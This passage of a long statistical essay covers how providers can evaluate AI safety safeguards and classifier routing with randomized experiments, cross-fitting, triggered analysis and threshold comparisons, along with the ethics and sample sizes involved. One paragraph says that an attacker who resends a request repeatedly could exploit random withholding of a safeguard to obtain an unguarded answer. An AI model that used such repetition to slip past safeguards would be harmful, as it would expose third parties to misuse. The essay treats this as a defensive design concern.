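| 0.00025 | 0.000143 | 0.0120 | 0.0071 |
| 0.000343 | 0.000069 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
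| 0.0005 | −0.000057 | none | 0.0100 |

The estimated standard error rises by almost half if the fold estimates scatter a little less than expected. If they scatter somewhat more, the variance estimate is negative, which is impossible for a true variance.

These swings are typical with five folds. If the fold estimates are normally distributed, S_F² has a standard deviation of 71% of its mean, or 0.000243 here. The formula multiplies S_F² by 0.8, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.000194 to an estimate whose target is 0.0000686. The formula gives a negative variance in about 29% of runs, even if the provider knows V₁ exactly.

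More requests don't reduce the noise in the estimated variance, because the relative noise in S_F² depends only on the number of folds. More folds make S_F² steadier but the estimated variance slightly noisier, because the estimate is then a smaller difference between two larger numbers. With K folds, the noise in the estimated variance is √(2(K − 1)) times the true variance, or 2.8 times for five folds and 4.2 times for ten.

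### Limiting the correction

Imai and Li (2021), in *Supplementary Materials for "Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules"*, warn that using the observed S_F² often yields a negative variance estimate, especially when K is small. They replace S_F² with the estimate of V₁ whenever S_F² is larger, so the estimated variance can't fall below V₁/K, which is what independent folds would give. In the table, this changes the negative variance to 0.0000686, for a standard error of 0.0083, and leaves the first two rows unchanged.

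The limit makes the variance estimate conservative, because it removes errors in one direction and leaves those in the other. In the example, the limit applies in about 41% of runs. The average estimated variance is 0.000143, about twice the true variance, and with ten folds it would be about 2.7 times the true variance. With five folds, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 97.6% of the time.

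The evalITR package follows the same rule. Li's *Estimation of the Population Average Value in Randomized Experiments Under Cross Validation* subtracts (K − 1)/K times the smaller of S_F² and the estimate of V₁. The corresponding code for the PAPE, in Li's *Estimation of the Population Average Prescription Effect in Randomized Experiments*, also sets any variance that is still negative to zero. The variance can still be negative when the estimated training covariance is large and negative. A standard error of exactly zero from this function may therefore mean that the variance estimate failed, but it can also be correct, as when every router flags every request.

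Imai and Li justify the limit by stating that the lemma implies V₁ ≥ E(S_F²). By the lemma, this inequality holds exactly when C ≥ 0, which is plausible for most routers but not guaranteed; it failed for the harmful safeguard with two folds. If C is negative, the true variance is below V₁/K, and the limit makes the interval a little wider than necessary.

Li and Imai's 2024 paper also has a slip in its remark on the largest possible gain. The remark gives the lowest variance that cross-fitting can reach, when the fold estimates are completely independent, as E(S_F²), but the paper's own formula gives E(S_F²)/K. Under independence C is zero, so E(S_F²) equals V₁, and the variance is V₁ − ((K − 1)/K)V₁ = V₁/K. In the example, the formula gives a standard error of 0.0083, while the remark gives 0.0185, the standard error from a single fold. The remark would therefore mean that testing on the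 other four folds had not reduced the standard error.

### Why no unbiased estimate exists

Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every population. Their paper is about prediction error, but the core of the argument also applies to policy values.

Each request contributes one number to the estimate, with some unknown mean μ. The variance of the average of these numbers depends on three quantities: the variance σ² of one contribution, the covariance ω between two contributions from the same fold, and the covariance γ between two from different folds. With n requests in folds of m,

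V = (1/n)σ² + ((m − 1)/n)ω + ((n − m)/n)γ

An estimator of V has to use products of contributions. The expected product is σ² + μ² for a contribution multiplied by itself, ω + μ² for two different contributions from the same fold, and γ + μ² for two from different folds. To match the coefficients of σ², ω and γ in V, the weights on these three kinds of product must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These weights add up to 1, so the estimator's expectation is V + μ². Removing μ² would require weights that add up to 0, so no set of weights can give an expectation of V.

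This doesn't contradict Theorem 4, which gives the exact variance but not an unbiased way to estimate it. The scatter within folds shows how far σ² exceeds ω, and the scatter between folds shows how far V₁ exceeds C. The training covariance ω itself remains unknown.

Imai and Li estimate the training covariance by applying all K routers to all n requests and measuring how often the same routers flag both requests in a pair. This uses more information than the estimators in Bengio and Grandvalet's proof, which use only each request's outcome under the one router tested on it. Imai and Li's covariance estimator tends to be too small, although they call it unbiased. Even if the five routers came from separate datasets, it would average only four-fifths of the true covariance, because it divides by K where an unbiased version would divide by K − 1. The routers actually share most of their training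 data, so they differ less than routers trained on separate datasets would, which makes the estimate even smaller.

Limiting S_F² therefore biases the complete variance estimate upward, and the estimated training covariance biases it downward. The intervals should be conservative when the learning procedure is stable, because the training covariance is then very small, but they may be too narrow when it is unstable. In the example where one training set in ten gives a bad router, more than half of all runs would contain five good routers. If the good routers are nearly identical, the estimated training covariance in those runs is close to zero, although the true value is 0.0009.

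### Coverage in simulations

Imai and Li tested their cross-fitted intervals on the same simulated data as their intervals for fixed policies. They used five folds and the LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. To approximate the true values, they generated 10,000 datasets for each setting, ran the whole procedure on every one and averaged the results. This would have taken too long for the two slower algorithms in their study, so they tested only the LASSO this way.

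| Quantity | Coverage of 95% intervals |
| --- | --- |
| Value | 96.4% to 97.3% |
| PAPE, no cap | 93.0% to 95.5% |
| PAPE, 20% cap | 94.8% to 96.8% |
| AUPEC | 95.9% to 99.0% |

Each range covers samples of 100, 500 and 2,000 units and both small and large treatment effects. The coverage rates for the value are close to the 97.6% expected from the idealized example. The lowest rate, 93.0%, is for the PAPE with 500 units and large effects. If it comes from 1,000 trials, as the results for fixed policies do, it is about three standard errors below 95%, so the intervals are probably not conservative in every setting.

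Cross-fitting also made the estimates more precise in the simulations. Imai and Li compare cross-fitted estimates from 500 units, split into five folds of 100, with fixed-policy estimates from 100 units. The standard deviation of the PAPE estimate fell from 0.124 to 0.052 with small effects and from 0.163 to 0.093 with large ones. If the estimates from the five folds had been independent, the standard deviations would have been 0.055 and 0.073. The comparison is rough because the fixed policy came from a different algorithm, but it suggests that cross-fitting achieved nearly all of the possible gain with small effects and less of it with large ones.

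### The Tennessee class-size data

Imai and Li also evaluated learned rules on 1,911 pupils from Project STAR, using both a single split, with 70% of the pupils for training and 30% for testing, and five-fold cross-fitting. The table gives the standard errors of the PAPE in test-score points, first under the single split and then under cross-fitting. BART adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

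| Algorithm | Cap | Reading | Math | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal forest | None | 1.14 → 0.77 | 1.18 → 0.80 | 1.18 → 0.71 |
| Causal forest | 20% | 1.23 → 0.69 | 1.29 → 0.73 | 1.18 → 0.64 |
| BART | None | 0 → 0.37 | 1.09 → 0.75 | 0.72 → 0.86 |
| BART | 20% | 1.30 → 1.05 | 1.25 → 1.15 | 1.17 → 0.66 |
| LASSO | None | 1.10 → 0.53 | 1.25 → 1.60 | 1.26 → 1.37 |
| LASSO | 20% | 1.18 → 1.41 | 1.32 → 1.48 | 1.19 → 1.34 |

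For causal forest, all six standard errors fell. The single split tested about 573 pupils and cross-fitting tested all 1,911, so if only the number of pupils mattered, the errors would fall to √(573/1,911) = 0.55 times their single-split values. The three errors with the 20% cap fell to between 0.54 and 0.57 times those values. These are roughly the smallest standard errors that Imai and Li's limit allows, so the limit probably applied to all three, and the folds may not have been quite as independent as these figures imply.

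For the LASSO, five of the six standard errors rose. Imai and Li attribute this to its rules varying a lot from fold to fold. That fits the results without a cap, where disagreement between the rules raises the training covariance. It fits the capped results less well, because the formula for capped rules has no separate training covariance, and large differences between the fold estimates would have lowered the standard error. The reported errors of 1.34 to 1.48 are close to the formula's maximum with 382 pupils per fold, which happens when the fold estimates nearly coincide. With five folds, that could be chance, or the fold estimates could really have been positively correlated.

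The extra precision changed one of the study's conclusions. Under the 20% cap, causal forest beat the LASSO on writing scores by 2.69 points in the single split, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 5.65. Under cross-fitting, the difference was 2.37 points, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.98. BART's advantage over the LASSO also became statistically significant. However, the standard errors of the AUPEC were larger under cross-fitting than under the single split, which Imai and Li attribute to large differences between folds.

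### Repeated splits

Another way to use all the data is to split it many times and combine the results. Victor Chernozhukov, Mert Demirer, Esther Duflo and Iván Fernández-Val proposed this for studying how treatment effects vary. Fava describes their method as taking the median, across splits, of the estimates, confidence intervals and p-values.

The median of many p-values needs a stricter threshold than a single p-value. Suppose no router from any split has a true benefit. Each split has a 2.5% chance of a p-value below 0.025, so on average 2.5% of splits have one. By Markov's inequality, the chance that at least half of the splits have p-values below 0.025 is at most 5%, however the splits depend on each other. A provider that wants a 5% error rate can therefore require a median p-value below 0.025. This threshold protects against the worst kind of dependence, so it is usually too cautious.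 Fava adds that the intervals are sure to cover the median target only if the estimates are concentrated enough, which requires, for example, a training sample that is large relative to the test sample.

Fava instead averages across splits and proves a central limit theorem for the average, which is approximately normal in large samples if the trained models converge to a limit as the data grow. The limit doesn't have to be a good model, and the models can approach it at any speed. Earlier theorems of this kind required stronger assumptions, such as a set rate at which the algorithm becomes insensitive to changes in its training data. Imai and Li's later work on how treatment effects vary also relies on assumptions about rates, according to Fava.

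Fava needs only a weak assumption, partly because the target is the average performance of the models actually trained. Chance variation in the training set then changes the target along with the estimate, so the training covariance mostly cancels out. In the example with five folds, the standard error would be about 0.0083, the same as for a fixed policy tested on all 2,000 requests. But the assumption excludes a procedure that keeps producing a bad router one time in ten no matter how much data it has. Theorem 4 covers that procedure, but the provider can't reliably estimate the procedure's training covariance.

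The normal approximation can also fail when the trained models stabilize. Fava shows that the usual confidence intervals may contain the true value too rarely when comparing the performance of two models, and sometimes when the trained model approaches a constant. Both cases are likely to arise with safeguards, because a provider will often compare a new router with the old one, and a router trained on a safeguard that rarely helps may learn never to flag anything. Fava offers a separate method for comparing two models that accounts for the dependence between splits.

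Fava found that repeated cross-fitting detected predictive power better than the alternatives, both in simulations and in data from Ghana used to predict which households would be poor 13 years later. Fava also provides a measure of whether another analyst with the same data but different splits would get a similar p-value, and Ritzwoller and Romano provide an algorithm for deciding when to stop repeating the cross-fitting. A provider should fix the number of repetitions in advance, because choosing the most favorable split would bring back the bias that cross-fitting removes.

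Repetition could also make Imai and Li's correction less noisy. The lemma holds for every random division into folds, so a provider can average S_F² over many divisions. In the example with policy f, averaging over 100 divisions would cut the noise in S_F² from 0.000243 to about 0.000024, and negative variance estimates would be very rare. The averaging would take 500 training runs and wouldn't improve the estimate of the training covariance. Imai and Li don't propose or test it.

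A provider that repeats the random split reuses the same requests, so the spread of the results across repetitions measures only the effect of the split. The standard error of their average shrinks toward zero as the repetitions increase, and it does not measure how the estimate would change with a new sample of requests.

A recent job-market study shows why very small standard errors need checking. Athey and Palikot (2026), in *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women*, trained rules for assigning 1,314 applicants to two Polish programs that help women move into technology jobs. They trained the rules on half of the applicants and tested them on the rest. With 15% of applicants in each program, the applicants the rule chose for mentoring found jobs an estimated 5.55 months sooner, with a standard error of 0.09. The average across both programs was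 4.34 months, with a standard error of 0.06. When they redid the analysis with Fava's repeated cross-fitting, the average was 4.60 months and the standard errors were smaller.

Testing on all the applicants instead of half would alone cut a standard error by about 29%. But the standard errors from the single split already look too small to include all the sampling uncertainty. In the experiment itself, mentoring raised employment in technology by 15 percentage points with a standard error of 5.7, more than a third of the effect, whereas the standard error of 0.09 is less than 2% of its effect. The two averages also differ by 0.26 months, over four times the reported standard error of 0.06, although some of that difference may come from training on more data.

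## Choosing which requests to randomize

The experiments so far have randomized the safeguard across all of a provider's traffic. That design can evaluate almost any policy, but it applies the safeguard to many requests that clearly don't need it and leaves some dangerous ones unguarded. A provider with a narrower question can often get a more precise answer, at less risk, by randomizing only some requests.

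### Ex-post and ex-ante evaluation

Ex-post evaluation means randomizing the safeguard itself and then using the data to evaluate a policy, as in all the examples above. Ex-ante evaluation means randomly assigning requests to either the policy or a comparison rule. Li and Imai compared the two designs for estimating the PAPE and found that the ex-ante design can be less precise, even though it tests the policy directly.

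In their ex-ante design, half of the units follow policy f and the other half enter a lottery that treats half of them at random. The estimate is the average outcome under f minus a weighted average of the lottery's treated and untreated groups, with weights that match the share of units that f treats. This design is less precise than an ex-post experiment because it involves two random draws instead of one, and because each unit helps to estimate only one side of the comparison instead of both. In simulations with 500 units, the ex-ante standard error was more than twice the ex-post one.

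The proof needs some simplifying assumptions. The first is that the groups have the equal sizes just described, and Li and Imai caution that the result may not hold for other sizes. The second is that the units f treats do at least as well with the treatment as the other units would, and that the units it leaves untreated do at least as well without the treatment as the treated ones would. The third is that, after subtracting a constant, the average of the two potential outcomes is zero both for the units f treats and for the rest. No single constant can achieve this if flagged requests tend to turn out worse than others, as they probably do in real traffic.

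It does hold in the invented population. With 2,000 requests, the PAPE of policy f has a standard error of 0.0150 in the ex-ante design and 0.0071 in the ex-post design with the best constant subtracted. The best group sizes for the ex-ante design would only lower its standard error to 0.0133.

Another advantage of ex-post evaluation is that one experiment can evaluate any number of policies, including ones nobody has trained yet, while an ex-ante experiment is mostly limited to evaluating the policy it randomized.

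### Testing a policy against the current rule

The PAPE compares a policy with a lottery, which few providers would want to run. They usually want to know whether a new policy is better than their current rule. An ex-ante experiment for this question doesn't need a lottery group. Unlike the policy and the lottery in the PAPE comparison, the new policy and the current rule make the same decision on most requests.

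Suppose the provider has no safeguard and wants to estimate the gain from policy f, which is 0.040 in the invented population. The table compares five ways to estimate this gain with 2,000 randomized requests, half in each group.

| What the provider randomizes | How it estimates the gain | Standard error | Flagged requests left unguarded | Unflagged requests guarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
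| Safeguard, all traffic | Outcomes as scored | 0.0137 | 150 | 850 |
| Safeguard, all traffic | Subtract 0.70 first | 0.0079 | 150 | 850 |
| Policy f or no safeguard | Compare overall means | 0.0131 | 150 | 0 |
| Policy f or no safeguard | Compare flagged requests only | 0.0079 | 150 | 0 |
| Safeguard, flagged requests only | Compare the two groups | 0.0029 | 1,000 | 0 |

Comparing overall means is imprecise because 1,700 of the 2,000 requests are unflagged. The system treats these the same way in both groups, so they only add noise. To leave them out, the provider has to run f's classifier on every request in both groups and log its decision, even where the system ignores that decision. The provider can then multiply the difference in average outcomes between guarded and unguarded flagged requests by the share of requests flagged. The standard error falls to 0.0079, the same as in the ex-post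 experiment with a constant subtracted, because both designs contain about 150 guarded and 150 unguarded flagged requests.

The two designs are equally precise here, and the ex-ante design is the better choice because it never guards an ordinary request. In the ex-post experiment, the safeguard prevents about 100 good outcomes on the 850 requests that f would have left alone. Li and Imai suggest preferring ex-post experiments because ex-ante ones may raise an ethical concern. That makes sense when an analyst can reuse data from an existing trial of the treatment. But for a provider that has to run a new experiment either way, the ethical argument may favor the ex-ante design.

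Because this design randomizes only the requests that f flags, it can also evaluate policies that flag only a subset of those requests, such as f with a higher threshold, but it can't evaluate policy g, which flags many requests that this experiment always leaves unguarded.

Estimating a safeguard's value more precisely requires leaving more flagged requests unguarded to see what happens without it. In the last row of the table, randomizing 2,000 flagged requests, which takes about 13,000 requests of ordinary traffic, cuts the standard error to 0.0029. But it leaves 1,000 flagged requests unguarded, two-thirds of them truly risky. This causes about 267 more bad outcomes than guarding them all, while leaving 150 unguarded causes about 40 more.

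With an uneven split, the provider can get the same precision from fewer unguarded requests. If f is already in use, guarded flagged requests are plentiful and expose nobody to new risk. With 5,000 of them for comparison, the provider needs to leave only about 90 flagged requests unguarded, instead of 150, to reach a standard error of 0.0079. This means withholding the safeguard from a random 1.8% of flagged requests. Enlarging the guarded group further helps very little, because nearly all the remaining noise comes from the unguarded group.

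### Randomizing only where two policies disagree

A provider that already has a safeguard will more often compare two policies than compare one policy with no policy. Policies f and g both flag every truly risky request, and neither flags ordinary ones. They disagree on only 15% of traffic, all benign requests that look risky, which g flags and f doesn't. The difference in their values, 0.030, comes entirely from these requests.

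The safest design therefore randomizes only the requests on which the two policies disagree. The system applies the safeguard when both policies flag a request, withholds it when neither does, and tosses a coin when they disagree. With 2,000 disputed requests, the standard error of the difference is 0.0026, compared with 0.0128 for assigning 2,000 requests of all kinds to f or g and comparing overall means. This design leaves no truly risky request unguarded, whereas randomizing the safeguard over 2,000 requests of all kinds would leave about 100 of them unguarded. If g is the current rule, users are better off during the experiment than before it, because about 1,000 benign requests avoid an unnecessary safeguard.

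The provider doesn't know in advance that the disputed requests are benign. If one in a hundred is a disguised attack, the experiment leaves about ten attacks unguarded. But launching f would leave all such attacks unguarded, so the experiment carries a smaller version of a risk the provider was already considering.

Companies that run online experiments have used this idea for years and call it "triggered analysis". *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (Das, Lee and Sinha, 2024) gives the example of a store that tests a new model for ordering product photos. On many visits the old and new models produce the same order, so those visits can't help the store compare them. Only the visits where the orders differ, called triggers, are informative. To find them, the store runs the model it isn't using for that visit in the background and compares the two outputs.

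Doing this for billions of visits takes a lot of computation, so Das and colleagues check only a random sample of visits and estimate how often each product triggers. On a real testing platform, their method reduced the standard error by 36.48%, equivalent to having about two and a half times as much data. Sampling adds a bias that shrinks as the sample grows, and in their simulations it had practically disappeared once they checked 0.1% of visits. A provider comparing two routers would rarely need to sample, because it only has to run a second classifier on each request, not generate a second answer.

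The background check must run in every group. *Zero to Hero* (2021) deals with one-sided triggering, the common case in which the check doesn't run in the control group and nobody records which of its members would have received the treatment. The same problem arises if a provider creates its unguarded group by switching the classifier off. The provider would then know which guarded requests were flagged, but not which unguarded requests to compare them with.

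Triggered analysis also assumes that the assignment doesn't change which units trigger. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes checking this by comparing the amount of triggering across the experimental groups before discarding the rest of the data. For a safeguard, the share of disputed requests should be about the same in each group, but it might differ if users rephrase requests after the safeguard blocks them. Even if the shares match, the assignment may affect what a user does later, so *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) recommends counting all of a user's activity after the first trigger, including days without a trigger.

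### A narrowed classifier boundary

The disagreement design seems well suited to changes such as Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier. The following is a proposal, and Anthropic hasn't described testing its classifiers this way.

Anthropic illustrated the update with a diagram that places requests on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful. The new classifier's boundary is closer to the harmful end than the old one's, and most requests between the two boundaries are probably benign. In the proposed experiment, both classifiers would run on every request. Requests flagged by both would go to Opus 5, and requests flagged by neither would stay with Fable. The system would randomly send half of the requests between the boundaries to Opus 5 and the other half to Fable. The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, so if the new classifier flags nothing that the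 old one allowed, roughly 85 of every 100 biology requests that used to fall back would be between the boundaries.

A retrained classifier probably flags a few requests that the old one did not. The provider could guard all of these, but the experiment would then measure only the effect of the flags that the update removed. To compare the two classifiers completely, the provider would have to randomize the newly flagged requests as well.

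The provider can first check for obvious problems without showing users any new answers. OpenAI tests candidate models by taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and generating a new one with the candidate. Anthropic could have Fable answer old requests from the disputed band and have reviewers read the answers. This would catch some dangerous answers in advance, though it wouldn't show what users do with them. The experiment could then start by letting Fable answer 1% of disputed requests and raise that share in stages if nothing goes wrong. Since traffic may change between stages, the provider should compare groups within each stage before combining the results.

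The main objection to randomizing within the safety margin is that it removes part of the protection the margin provides. This is a reason to start with a small share of requests and to keep the disputed band narrow. It is a weaker reason to reject the experiment if the alternative is to remove that part of the margin for everyone at once.

### Requests that always get the safeguard

A provider may decide never to withhold the safeguard on some requests. Anthropic, for example, intends Fable's classifiers to block every prohibited cybersecurity use. An experiment can't measure the safeguard's benefit on these requests, however large the experiment is.

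The provider can still measure the value of a policy that guards all of these requests, because that value depends only on their outcomes with the safeguard, which the provider observes. It can also compare two such policies, since these requests have the same outcomes under both. It can't measure the gain over having no safeguard, because that requires the missing outcomes without the safeguard.

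Without further assumptions, the provider can only bound that gain. Suppose it always applies the safeguard to the truly risky requests in the invented population, which make up 10% of traffic and average 0.90 with the safeguard. Without it, they could average anywhere from 0 to 1, so the safeguard's effect on them lies between −0.10 and +0.90, and policy f's total gain lies between −0.020 and +0.080. This range includes both the true gain of 0.040 and zero. Its width equals the share of traffic that the provider always guards, and more data won't narrow it.

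The range is much wider if the outcome weights harm heavily. If the worst outcome scores −40 instead of 0, the upper limit rises from 0.080 to 4.08. So worst-case limits are least informative for the requests with the greatest possible harm, which are also the ones a provider is least willing to randomize.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, 2021) use such limits to choose a new policy when the current one always makes the same decision for the same kind of case. For each candidate policy, they use the observed outcomes where it agrees with the current policy and assume the worst plausible outcomes elsewhere. They then pick the candidate with the best worst case. The current policy is one of the candidates and its value is known, so the chosen policy can't be worse if the assumptions hold. The method keeps the current decision wherever the data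 can't show that a change would help.

If we assume only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the method usually can't justify any change, except when an action's drawbacks outweigh even its best possible result. To learn more, Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that average outcomes change only gradually with a unit's characteristics (Lipschitz continuity). In their worked example, the current rule treats everyone with a covariate of 10 or more, although the treatment would help everyone. The method safely lowers the cutoff to 4, which raises the average outcome by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% if everyone were treated.

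Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and a provider always applies a safeguard to scores above 80. In an experiment on the other requests, those scoring 80 have an average outcome of 0.60 without the safeguard. If the average can't change by more than 0.01 per point, requests scoring 90 must average between 0.50 and 0.70 without the safeguard. If they average 0.85 with it, the safeguard raises their average outcome by between 0.15 and 0.35. But if the average can change by 0.03 per point, the effect is between −0.05 and +0.55, and the provider can't tell whether the safeguard helps these requests.

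The conclusion therefore depends on a limit that the provider can't check, because it has no unguarded outcomes above 80. The assumption that harm changes gradually with the score is also questionable for misuse. A request for a working malware program might score only slightly higher than a general question about malware but lead to much more harm.

The guarantee is also weaker in finite samples. With a probability the provider chooses, the policy is worse than the current rule by at most an error term. If outcomes run from 0 to 1 and the provider accepts a 5% chance of failure from sampling, one part of that error term is 0.54 with 2,000 units, and reducing it to 0.01 takes nearly six million. These figures are upper bounds, and the actual error is probably much smaller, but the guarantee doesn't rule out an error as large as the bound.

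Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 criminal cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a scoring system flags arrestees at raised risk of a new violent offense. An experiment had randomized whether the judge saw the scores, but the scores followed fixed rules. The method could safely flag fewer people only if they assumed that the harm from a violent offense was low enough. When the assumed harm was high, the method kept the existing rule. It would probably also keep the existing rule for a safeguard against catastrophic misuse, so it may be more useful for adjusting milder safeguards.

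### Comparisons at a threshold

A provider that won't randomize at all can still learn something by comparing requests that score just above a classifier's threshold, and so get the safeguard, with otherwise very similar requests that score just below it and don't. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used a regression discontinuity design on 412 million Facebook comments. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. The researchers compared comments within five percentage points of each threshold, giving more weight to the closest. Because user reports and other systems also affected what happened to a comment, they used the fuzzy version of the design, which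 requires only that the probability of intervention jump at the threshold.

Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads that had 20 or fewer comments, even among other participants. Users whose comments Facebook deleted also broke fewer rules afterward. They posted less at first but gradually returned to their earlier level. Hiding comments had small effects that were not statistically significant. These results show that a company can measure how moderation affects behavior without running an experiment.

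The design assumes that average outcomes, both with and without the intervention, would change smoothly across the threshold. This assumption fails if attackers can adjust a request until it scores just below the threshold, because the requests on the two sides are no longer alike.

The result also applies only at the threshold, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out. Suppose policy f's classifier scores every truly risky request above every benign one. The requests at its threshold are then benign, and the safeguard lowers their outcomes by 0.20, even though it raises outcomes by 0.27 on average across all the requests f flags. From a threshold comparison, a provider could correctly conclude that it should raise the threshold a little, but it would be wrong to conclude that the safeguard lowers outcomes overall.

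Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai (2022), in *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs*, extend the comparison to places where groups have different cutoffs. They use data from a Colombian student loan program in which each region set its own minimum test score. Outcomes in a region with a low cutoff show how loans affect students whom a region with a high cutoff would reject. The method assumes that the difference between two groups' average outcomes changes only gradually with the score, and it considers only cutoffs within the existing range. In Colombia, it found new cutoffs with small estimated gains in college enrollment.

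A provider that sets different thresholds for different products could try the same approach. It would also have to assume that moving a threshold affects a request only by changing whether the safeguard applies. This assumption fails if users of one product learn its threshold and write their requests differently.

### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

Randomizing can be justified partly because safeguards can also do harm. If a safeguard worsens an answer about a drug interaction, the person who asked may suffer for it. When the provider doesn't know whether a safeguard helps on some kind of request, applying it to everyone is also a gamble. Medical researchers make a similar argument under the name equipoise: a trial is acceptable when experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. An experiment can also limit the damage from a bad decision, because a provider that sees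 harm in a small random group can stop before the harm reaches everyone.

This argument is strongest for disputed requests, where the provider would seriously consider either decision for all users. It hardly applies to requests for ransomware or biological weapons, because a provider that already believes an unguarded answer could be catastrophic would keep the safeguard whatever the result.

The main argument against randomizing is that the risk often falls on people outside the experiment. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say randomized experiments on moderation are difficult partly because leaving some users unmoderated means leaving up content that may hurt others. They add that malicious users could exploit the randomization. If each flagged request has an independent 3% chance of going unguarded, an attacker who sends the same request 100 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one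 unguarded answer. Keeping the same assignment for repeated requests would help, though an attacker can open more accounts.

Consent doesn't solve this problem. A patient who joins a medical trial accepts risks mostly to themselves, but a user who consents to an unguarded answer about malware could harm other people who don't know the experiment exists. Consent is more relevant when the safeguard protects the user, as with OpenAI's routing of conversations that show acute distress. But people in distress may not be in a condition to consent, and accepting long terms of service is weak evidence that anyone agreed to this particular risk.

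Announcing publicly that some flagged requests go unguarded also gives attackers a reason to keep trying, but users cannot meaningfully consent to an experiment kept secret from them. A reasonable compromise may be to announce that randomization happens within the safety margin and never for prohibited uses, to let users opt out, and to have people outside the product team review the plan. If many users opt out, the results apply only to those who stay.

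Vetted volunteers would be a better group to ask. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives biology professionals models with more permissive safeguards. Its members could agree to have some of their requests randomly assigned to one of two models, with much less risk to outsiders. The experiment would show how much the safeguard hinders legitimate researchers, but very little about the harm it prevents, because Anthropic has already screened out most of the people likely to cause it.

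### Published experiments

No AI developer appears to have published an experiment that withheld a safeguard at random. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT wrote in September 2025 that the company had "started testing" its safety router, but the statement, which Willison reproduced, doesn't describe the test's design or results. Anthropic exempts selected users from certain classifier restrictions, so a difference between their outcomes and everyone else's could come from the selection rather than the exemption.

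Anthropic has also withheld a safeguard by accident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use turned off blocking and logging of flagged content. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from attempts to test the system. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is weak evidence about the safeguard's value, because contractors aren't typical users and there was no comparison group with the safeguard on.

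The closest precedent comes from payment fraud. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe evaluates a model that blocks suspicious charges. Stripe cannot see whether a blocked charge was fraudulent, which makes it hard to measure the model's errors or train a better one. The solution is to allow a small random share of the charges that the model would have blocked. Stripe warns merchants of a similar problem with rules that would let previously blocked payments through.

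In Manapat's invented example, the model would block 100,000 of a million charges, but the company lets 5% of those 100,000 through. Of these 5,000 charges, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so the company estimates that 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. The model didn't flag another 10,000 fraudulent charges, so it identifies about 89% of all fraud (80,000 of 90,000).

Manapat recommends making the chance of release depend on the score. The company would release the most charges just above the threshold, where it is least certain which charges are fraudulent, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores. A fixed budget, such as $10,000 of deliberate fraud losses a month, can limit the cost. Releasing more charges narrows the error bars but causes more fraud. The low release rates at high scores make the estimate less stable, because each charge released there gets a very large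 weight.

An AI provider could copy this scheme within its safety margin, with release rates that fall to exactly zero for prohibited uses. The budget is harder to copy, because a provider that releases a dangerous answer may never learn how much harm it caused. Stripe can add up its losses and stop when they reach the limit, since a fraudulent charge costs a known amount of money and the cardholder usually disputes it within weeks or months.

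## Measuring harm that is rare, delayed or misjudged

The examples so far assume that the provider can score every outcome correctly soon after the answer. This assumption is often realistic for help, but much less so for serious harm. Few requests lead to serious harm, it mostly happens after the user has left the conversation, and the provider may depend on another AI model to recognize it.

### How many requests rare harm takes

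Suppose that one unguarded request in 10,000 leads to harm and that a safeguard halves this rate to one in 20,000. The number of requests needed in each arm (the guarded group and the unguarded group) is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the harm rates without and with the safeguard. The 1.96 is for a test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The answer is about 470,000 requests per arm. The experiments with 2,000 requests in earlier examples would contain 0.15 harmful outcomes on average.

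| Harm rate without the safeguard | Requests per arm to detect a halving | Chance of no harm in 5,000 unguarded requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 4,670 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 61% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 95% |

In every row, the experiment needs about 47 harmful outcomes in the unguarded arm and half as many in the guarded arm.

Randomizing only flagged requests leaves far fewer requests unguarded, but it doesn't reduce the traffic needed or the number of harmful outcomes. If a classifier flags 1% of traffic and catches all the harm, the harm rate among flagged requests is 1%, so 4,670 of them per arm are enough. The provider still needs about 930,000 requests of ordinary traffic to find enough flagged requests for both arms, and about 47 harmful outcomes still occur in the unguarded arm.

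Safety tests run before launch are also often too small for such comparisons. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight widely used test suites to detect a drop in the harm rate from an assumed 1% to 0.5%. None reached 80% power, and AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, reached 22.6%.

### When no harm occurs

An experiment with no harmful outcomes still gives an upper limit on the harm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no harm in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no harm in 1,000 guarded requests, the provider can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 requests without harm.

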